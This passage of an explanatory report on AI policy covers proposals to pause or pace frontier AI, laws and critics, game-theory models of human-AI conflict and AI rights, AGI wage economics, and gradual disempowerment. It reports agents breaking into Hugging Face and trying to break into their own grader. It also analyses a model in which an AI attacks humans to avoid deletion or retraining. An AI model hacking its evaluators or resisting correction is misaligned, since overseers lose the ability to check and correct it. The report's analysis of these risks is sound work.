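The estimated fall of a half is shaky. In a later version with more than 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, the same economists found that less experienced people briefly wrote more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence of evasion doesn't depend on how code is measured, and it suggests that people may get around a ban if a single country tries to go without AI while others keep it. It has little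 bearing on a halt to training, since Italians could reach ChatGPT only because it was still running elsewhere.

### Promises to stop

Companies then began promising to halt development themselves if the risks became too great. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself.

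Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while its competitors raced ahead. As far as outsiders know, the commitment had never stopped a training run.

OpenAI's promise was tested in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI didn't confirm that it had. It did shut down the unreleased model involved, and Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. So OpenAI stopped for a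 while, but it alone decided whether its pledge applied, which makes promises of this kind weak even when the company means well.

### The calls of summer 2026

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI worldwide. It wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories "in multiple countries" to agree, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Kaplan's objection in February had been to stopping alone, so the call is less of a reversal than it may seem. The timing still raised suspicion because Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. Scientific American reports that sceptics saw the call as business strategy.

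Six days later, Amodei asked for a more immediate measure, mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) adds that he expected even tougher rules would be needed if AI became more threatening.

The Trump administration opposes slowing AI, but it was already holding models back for security reasons, with few published rules. That summer Anthropic entirely suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most powerful models in the world, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Because GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, officials also made OpenAI delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers. The government did not require either company to stop training.

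On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, and more than 1,200 had signed it by the next day. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The statement asks the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

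The 2026 letter asked for much less than the 2023 letter, and its signatories were far more powerful. Most of the 2023 signatories were outsiders asking companies to stop. The 2026 signatories, who were building the most advanced models, said that competition kept them from stopping and asked a government to help.

### Amodei's two essays

In September Amodei went further than the statement he had signed and argued that companies should slow down now. In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he cited the growing use of AI to build AI and the Hugging Face incident as reasons, and proposed three steps.

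The first step is for every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with nearly the same access as employees. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and could check both how a company trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and OpenAI has also committed to it. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is "legally challenging" and will need government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree. The third step is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while the United States keeps its controls on exports to China.

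The second essay, on 30 November, turned this plan into five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a dangerous one, even inside the company.
3. All frontier companies admit embedded evaluators.
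4. Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency can lengthen the wait.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until their safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei wants this law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also says a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

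In the same essay he calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with his fifth principle. A law that stops a company from training a stronger model until its safeguards catch up would impose a pause on that company. He seems to be rejecting a general halt, in which everyone stops whether or not their safeguards are good enough. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is weaker than the commitment the company dropped in February, because that was a written policy and he names no evidence that would persuade the company to stop.

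### What the companies then did

Parekh writes that Altman, Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the September plan within hours. Altman said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This was a real sacrifice in a competitive market, but a brief one, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

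The White House accord followed on 29 September, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: a company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

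None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. OpenAI presented new products the same day that were meant to make AI more independent. Altman said the company would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

Two months later Anthropic published its own list of measures. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, besides the 14-day wait and the delay to pretraining, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better filter out misuse, which delayed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Researchers can still use a new model for safety work during the 14 days. The company describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

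The training delay is hard to check from outside. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to use its computing for the later stages anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators would be better placed to find out, which is a good argument for putting Amodei's first step ahead of the others.

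OpenAI responded the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would measure ability by perplexity, meaning how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The proposal has not held back any AI development yet, and the companies still have to agree on how to measure ability before they can keep to a shared limit.

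### Laws and bills

Existing laws require less than Amodei asks for. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers describes both in *New York RAISE Act*). The European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks since August 2025. These laws may slow a company slightly by giving it more to do before a release, but none limits how fast it can improve its models.

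Several bills would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals in the American Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a very long time at the pace Amodei describes. Of these bills, only Sanders's would stop development outright.

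None of the bills has become law. Parekh points out that their chances improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But Trump can still veto them, and he would rather let the companies regulate themselves.

### The opponents of pacing

The most common objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Sacks used the phrase to describe Amodei's November plan. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) tells the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The objection has some merit. Amodei's second step does need the government's help, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce, as a cartel does.

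Scott Alexander replied in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which argues that experts with no ties to AI companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to protect. This is persuasive evidence that the leaders are sincere, but not that the rules they propose are good, because sincere people can also write rules that suit them.

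Karpf makes that second complaint. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but says nobody can count on an industry to restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* he notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors get results because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Amodei's November principles partly address this objection, since they would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model.

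The details of Anthropic's proposals matter more than its motives. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would burden Anthropic and spare small firms, the opposite of what usually happens in regulatory capture. But in October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. It was weaker than the main bill already before Congress and would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company called that wording imprecise and promised to change it. Amodei called for a federal floor six weeks later.

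Others object to any slowdown, no matter who writes the rules. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023): "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." His sentence leaves out the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. Amodei takes the objection seriously because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a one-year delay would lead to a great many deaths, so his case for pacing AI depends on it reducing the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh them.

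Trump objected to a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown too, and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA disagreed with Amodei's September plan. NVIDIA sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, although Karpf's argument implies that people on both sides have money at stake. According to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so a government that slowed AI would risk the savings of millions of voters.

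Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded to the September essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, and Beijing described the calls for a slowdown as coming from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the world, and he wanted to cooperate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips. From Beijing, this looks like an offer to slow down together on terms that keep China behind. Judging by models of a joint pause, the country in second place probably needs a better offer. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

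Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume it slowly only if negotiations failed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that the strategy also makes competitors race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate". Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

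More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, was a researcher who had left the company over safety. Anthropic announced its delays less than two weeks later. The company says it acted on its own initiative, and nobody outside can tell how much the criticism influenced the decision.

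### Who has slowed down, and at what cost

Among all these calls and promises, only a handful of measures held anything back.

| Who acted | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | Four weeks | Privacy law |
| US government, summer 2026 | Two Anthropic models | Several weeks | Export controls |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face breach | Its own training | A temporary halt | The breach |
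| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Danger of misuse |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | To slow AI that builds AI |

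In every case, one regulator, government or company acted alone and had the power to do so immediately. No two companies have yet stopped anything together, although nearly every call since 2023 has been for companies to do so. Four of the seven measures affected only what customers could use. These may have prevented some misuse, but a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one.

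Most of the halts had a specific trigger, such as a breach, a failed test or a legal order. General warnings had much less effect by themselves. The main exception is Anthropic's six-week training delay, which the company says was not caused by any incident. It is the best evidence so far that a developer will slow its own research as a precaution. But Anthropic was unusually well placed to do so, because it was ahead of its rivals and had just raised money from the public. A company that was behind and short of cash would find such a delay much harder.

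The delay also seems to have done Anthropic little harm. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7% that morning. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and some investors may have bought because they think a careful company is less likely to cause a disaster. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that the company's 14 days are far fewer than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to commercial pressure. Nobody has yet accepted a delay long enough to lose the lead, and Lifland expects even a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

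## How humans and advanced AI might live together

The delays so far have been too short to postpone the question of how people would live alongside AI that matches or exceeds their abilities. AI might remain a tool that people direct, become a party with its own interests and legal standing, or become humanity's successor.

Today's law treats AI as a tool. A company owns its models like any other software and may copy, change or delete them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep AI in this role, and Pope Leo's view that AI doesn't think in any full sense is consistent with that. The arrangement works only if AI reliably does what its owners intend, and if they can still check its work when the AI becomes too fast and complicated for them to follow. It also leaves open who controls the AI, and an obedient system would be as useful to a dictator as to a hospital.

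In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for treating advanced AI as a party, with some of the rights that corporations already have. Their proposal depends on AI responding to incentives and on people having something that AI needs, but not on AI being conscious or friendly.

A few people welcome AI as a successor to humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligent machines to children who would one day seek their own fortunes while their aged parents faded away. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training now common in AI, has argued in talks that people should prepare for succession and not fear it. This view depends on whatever is valuable about humanity being able to carry on in machines. Nobody knows whether AI experiences anything, and if it doesn't, humanity would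 be leaving the future to machines that experience nothing. Succession isn't coexistence as defined here, because humans would lose their say, but it could happen without anyone choosing it.

### Why each side would strike first

Salib and Goldstein consider a misaligned AI that can plan around what others will do and is roughly as capable as people. It might win a fight with humanity but couldn't count on winning. They accept that forbidding such AI until developers can make it safe "might be wise, if feasible", but they ask what the law should do if somebody builds it anyway.

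In their model, humans and the AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking means switching the AI off, retraining it or otherwise ending its pursuit of its own goals. For the AI, it means permanently stopping people from interfering. The outcomes have these scores:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
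| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that rival states face over a joint pause. Attacking brings humans 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AI leaves them alone, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

The scores reflect fairly ordinary motives. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would rather run a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, and the courts and police would back the owner's right to delete the old model. Deletion would stop the AI from achieving its goals, whatever they are, so it has a reason to resist. Neither side can safely stop halfway, because an opponent that survives may strike back. Threatening to punish the AI achieves nothing, since it already expects to be deleted.

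Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. If a successful surprise attack were worth less than peace, perhaps because war would wreck the chip factories the AI needs, two sides that trusted each other would leave each other alone. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### How trade could keep the peace

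One remedy would be to promise the AI that nobody will delete it or change its goals. Its owners could still make it work for them but would have to treat it better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys on these terms gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from a war, so peace holds.

But this peace is fragile. The AI must get at least 1,000, and humans must keep at least the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a one-sided victory were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough to satisfy both. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every concession leaves humans with less and they could later withdraw it.

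Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights that benefit both sides: to make contracts, to hold property, and to sue anyone who damages the AI or its property. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. At present it would gain nothing from such a deal, because its owner could take the proceeds. If the courts enforced the contract, each trade in the model would be worth 3 to each side. Trade can continue, whereas a war can happen only once, so after 1,667 trades each side would have earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized.

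That figure assumes both sides are perfectly patient. Salib and Goldstein say that impatience would generally just mean more trades are needed, but this is true only if trade is frequent enough. Suppose each side values next year's gains at 5% less than this year's. Even endless trade then beats a single prize of 5,000 only if it brings in at least 250 a year, which takes about 84 trades. Billions of people trading with AI would easily pass that threshold at first, but trade could later fall below it if AI has less and less use for what people sell.

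A foreseeable end to trade threatens peace before trade ends. If both sides know which trade will be the last, each has a reason to attack at that point. Each then has a reason to attack one step earlier, before the other does, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step back to the present. Salib and Goldstein note that the peaceful outcome in their model depends on the game having no fixed number of rounds. An AI that could predict when human work would become worthless to it might attack before then.

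War remains possible even with trade, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Rights make peace worth choosing, but each side must believe that the other will choose it too. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice if the chance that the other side will also trade is at least one in six. If trade is worth only 6,000, that chance must be at least one in two.

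*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the game to a world where people and AI already depend on each other. If AI runs supply chains and electricity grids but doesn't rely heavily on people, it scores 4,000 by attacking peaceful humans and 3,500 by leaving them alone. It therefore attacks, and humans, who can predict this, attack too. If AI relies heavily on human workers to maintain and expand its data centres, it scores only 3,000 by attacking and 4,000 by staying peaceful. These numbers are also invented, but they show that peace depends on whether AI needs people, not only on whether people need AI. Keeping humans in charge of power stations and chip factories might therefore be a useful safety measure, though the owners will want to automate them.

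Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. None of these groups could copy itself or learn to do everything the other did, so the evidence is weakest for AI that could, which would be the most dangerous kind.

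### Whether AI would keep the law

A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on small contracts that courts can enforce. They also rely on the law's influence over people, since judges won't uphold an AI's contract if the AI is legally property, and companies won't give an outdated model a bank account unless the law requires it. Changing the law would also show the AI that humans intend to trade.

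If an AI owns property, a court can confiscate it, so Salib and Goldstein would combine rights with duties. An AI might have to keep records for regulators, and the law might forbid it to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. They would deny it rights to privacy and to unlimited copying, and they take no firm position on whether it should vote. Courts would base fines on how far an offence moved the AI towards uncontrollable power, since such offences might do no immediate harm.

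All of this depends on catching offenders. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the program grading them, which was the closest thing they had to an inspector. An AI that behaves this way might attack the enforcement system whenever that is easier than complying. It's also unclear what it would mean to fine one copy of a model that runs as a million copies.

Salib and Goldstein expect rights to help only with AI of intermediate strength. People can control a weaker AI without giving it rights, and an AI strong enough to defeat humans without losses would have no reason to respect human rights or its own contracts. Giving rights to an AI of intermediate strength is still risky, because it could use its earnings to become overwhelmingly strong. Salib and Goldstein reply that, at worst, rights delay a war that would otherwise be almost certain. This assumes that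 war is the alternative. If governments could stop companies from building such AI in the first place, that would be better than delaying a war until humans faced a stronger opponent.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes a looser arrangement, "conditional mutualism under governance". Chakraborty thinks obedience, which Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics required of robots, is the wrong model for systems that learn and that change the people who use them. Humans and AI would instead develop together as long as both benefit, people can reverse what has been done, and institutions protect human dignity and share the gains fairly. In Chakraborty's simulations, too little governance leads to domination by one side and too much stifles development. The simulations use no data on real societies, so they illustrate the idea but can't show how much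 governance is enough. The proposal is also much less specific than Salib and Goldstein's about what a court would do.

### Why AI might still hire people

AI might outdo people at every task and still gain by trading with them. Economists call the reason comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. Although the lawyer is faster, she hires the accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings.

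The same reasoning can apply to AI if chips are scarce. Suppose an AI can use an hour of a chip's time either to produce research worth $1,000 or to guide a robot that services ten racks of servers. A person can service one rack an hour. The AI gives up $100 of research for each rack it services, so it gains by hiring a person at any wage below $100 an hour, even though it works ten times as fast.

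But the wage can collapse without the person getting worse at the job. If chips become so plentiful that an extra hour of research is worth only $10, the AI will pay at most $1 per rack. The same happens if research stays valuable but the robot learns to service 1,000 racks an hour. Comparative advantage still guarantees some wage at which hiring a person makes sense, but nobody can live on that wage if food and shelter cost $2 for every hour worked.

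The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that the number of working horses in Britain peaked only in 1901, at about 3.25 million, long after steam power had arrived. Railways had taken over long journeys, but horses still hauled goods over short distances and ploughed the fields. After the petrol engine arrived, the number fell to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark observes that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage wouldn't have paid for the horse's feed. Decades of rising demand for human work would likewise not prove that the demand will last.

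Comparative advantage also fails if people use up whatever AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can gain by paying them in food or medicine. If it is short of energy, feeding a worker adds to the shortage. Salib and Goldstein admit that such an AI would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would develop fusion power and remove the shortage. But more energy would allow more data centres, which would then need more land and more energy.

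Competition for land could hurt people even if no one seizes anything. A field can grow food or hold solar panels for a data centre, and its owner will usually let it to whoever pays more. Landowners could gain a lot, while people who rent their homes and live on wages could be outbid.

### Wages when AI can do all work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect pay in the long run. He defines AGI as AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.

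He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or live performance, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Any bottleneck work left to people alone would hold everything else back, because computing power keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't.

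Pay then cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If replacing an accountant takes computing worth $30,000 a year, no employer will pay the accountant more than that. Performers and craftspeople may keep their jobs, but only because they cost less than the machines that could replace them. As companies add chips, output grows but this limit on pay does not rise, so labour's share of national income, which is around 60% in the United States today, falls towards zero.

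Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, even as labour's share of income falls to zero. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and carry on as before. In an efficient market they would do so if it paid better, so their total pay outside the zone must be at least as high as it would be inside. When Restrepo's model also lets AI do science, his equations imply that production workers' pay keeps rising as technology improves, though always more slowly than output.

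The argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce things. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo answers that AI would help supply more of both, and that wages and rents together would still rise. But a rise in that total may not help workers who pay rent and collect none. The result also concerns wages as a whole, and some workers would lose even if others gained more. Restrepo expects sudden drops in pay if computing is plentiful and AI masters one skill after another.

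His "long run" may not be very long. By the estimates he cites, the world's eight billion brains can do between 80,000 and eight million times as much computing as all its machines could in 2023. If machine capacity doubled every six months, as computing power does in Gan's model of a joint pause, it would match the brains' capacity in about 8 to 12 years. If AI needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work, labour's share could still be anything up to half at that point.

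*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is less reassuring. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that AI automates progressively harder ones. If there are always enough harder tasks that AI cannot yet do, people always have work and wages may rise for ever. If human abilities have an upper limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Shortages of things in fixed supply, such as land, can deepen the fall. Wages may also rise for years before they collapse, because workers are in demand for the remaining tasks. Low unemployment and good pay, as in America in 2026, are therefore compatible with either outcome.

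*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts the change into one formula:

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

Output depends on technology, capital, and the sum of human labour and machines that do the same work. Because labour and machines are added together, one more worker adds no more to output than one more machine. As the number of machines grows, wages fall and output rises. The extra output is more than enough to compensate the people who lose, but whether they receive it depends on politics.

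### Losing influence without an enemy

People could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever attacks anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want, so firms produce it. If AI replaces the workers, firms have less reason to produce what people want, even if nobody intends that result.

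Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI. A company whose managers check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and investors will prefer the rival. Students and employers speed up the shift because they don't want to pay for training in skills they expect AI to have soon. People's influence over the whole economy can shrink even if each manager and investor acts sensibly and each AI does exactly what it was told, so keeping AI as an obedient tool isn't enough to guarantee coexistence.

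States have also needed their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped bring about public schooling and wider voting rights. Even dictators rely on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government funded by taxes from AI companies that policed its streets with machines would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI to draft the laws, explain them and carry them out.

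Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but AI could keep spreading a harmful ideology because the ideology would no longer need human followers to survive. People may also come to prefer AI companions, which are endlessly patient, and hear about the world mainly through them.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In the mild case, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people become richer but have less and less control over what the economy does. This could happen through peaceful trade. Suppose AI systems are allowed to own property and start with 1% of the world's wealth. Their wealth grows by 20% a year, while human wealth grows by 5%. After about 34 years, the AI systems own more than half of all wealth, although people are over five times as rich as at the start. In the severe case,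 absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems put these to more profitable use.

Oil states are the best evidence for this argument. Governments funded by oil have often been less answerable to their people than governments funded by taxes. But Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Oil money seems to do the most damage where citizens have little power to begin with. The comparison with AI isn't exact, since Norway still needs Norwegians to run its schools, army and civil service.

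*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts like this one for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The criticism is fair, because firms and states will still need people unless AI can do nearly everything. A pause would therefore help against gradual disempowerment if it began before AI could replace most people. But merely slowing AI wouldn't remove the incentives that drive disempowerment.

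Kulveit hopes that humanity will get better at acting together, but *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why this may become harder as AI spreads. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby governments and sway public opinion, much as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

### Ownership, taxes and votes

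Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own part of what replaces them. This is the most promising response to both the wage forecasts and the fear of disempowerment. If the American economy grew a hundredfold, a public stake paying out 5% of national income would provide about eight times as much as all American wages do now. Land prices would also be higher, so the money would buy less than that figure suggests.

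Restrepo suggests either a universal income, funded from the gains of those who own computing power, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) warns that wealth will otherwise concentrate in a small elite, and considers a tax on AGI or a basic income. A share that each citizen owns is probably safer than a benefit that parliament votes on every year, though a determined government could take away either.

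Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on a government payment have lost much of their influence over the government, which has gained power over them. This is a good argument against relying on redistribution alone. But people with neither wages nor a share of the gains would have even less power, so it is a poor argument against redistribution itself.

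National schemes also leave out most of the world. A country with few data centres could lose its export industries to AI and have little to tax. A country that taxes AI heavily risks losing data centres to one that doesn't, so rivalry between states makes AI harder to tax as well as harder to pause.

Political institutions have to protect people's influence as well as their income. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how much of national income goes to AI systems, how much AI spends without supervision, and how many major business decisions it makes. They would also limit the influence that AI can accumulate and strengthen human control over institutions. Laws could, for example, reserve judgeships and command of the police and army for humans. Voters would have to keep supporting such rules even though people would be slower and more expensive than the machines.

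Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI own property conflicts with limits on AI's influence. Owning property may give AI a reason to keep the peace, but it also lets AI accumulate wealth that it could use to outbid people. The duties they propose would restrain how AI uses its money, but not how much it has. A cap or tax on AI wealth would protect people better, but nobody has worked out where to set it. If it were too heavy, AI would have little to gain from trade and the peace would weaken.

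The best time to settle these matters is probably before AI can do all work, because strikes would have no effect once nobody needed workers. Britain's workers won the vote and the right to bargain through unions while the mills still needed them.

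## What AI in use shows about living with it

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and researchers have begun to measure how this affects them. The clearest evidence comes from controlled experiments that randomly choose who gets the AI. If the groups differ afterwards, the AI is probably the reason. But most of these experiments last minutes or weeks, and the models they test are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

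### Working on the same task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, which would lift an average participant above about 74% of those working alone. But the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

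*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a split within that average. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. For example, Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it had 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

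Most of the systems in the 2024 review were older than today's chatbots. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update covering only generative AI, using AI agents to do the searching, reading and calculating. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern in 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers test the AI by itself. Results varied greatly between experiments. Combinations tended to do better when the person and the AI took different parts of the job, although dividing the work may not have been the cause.

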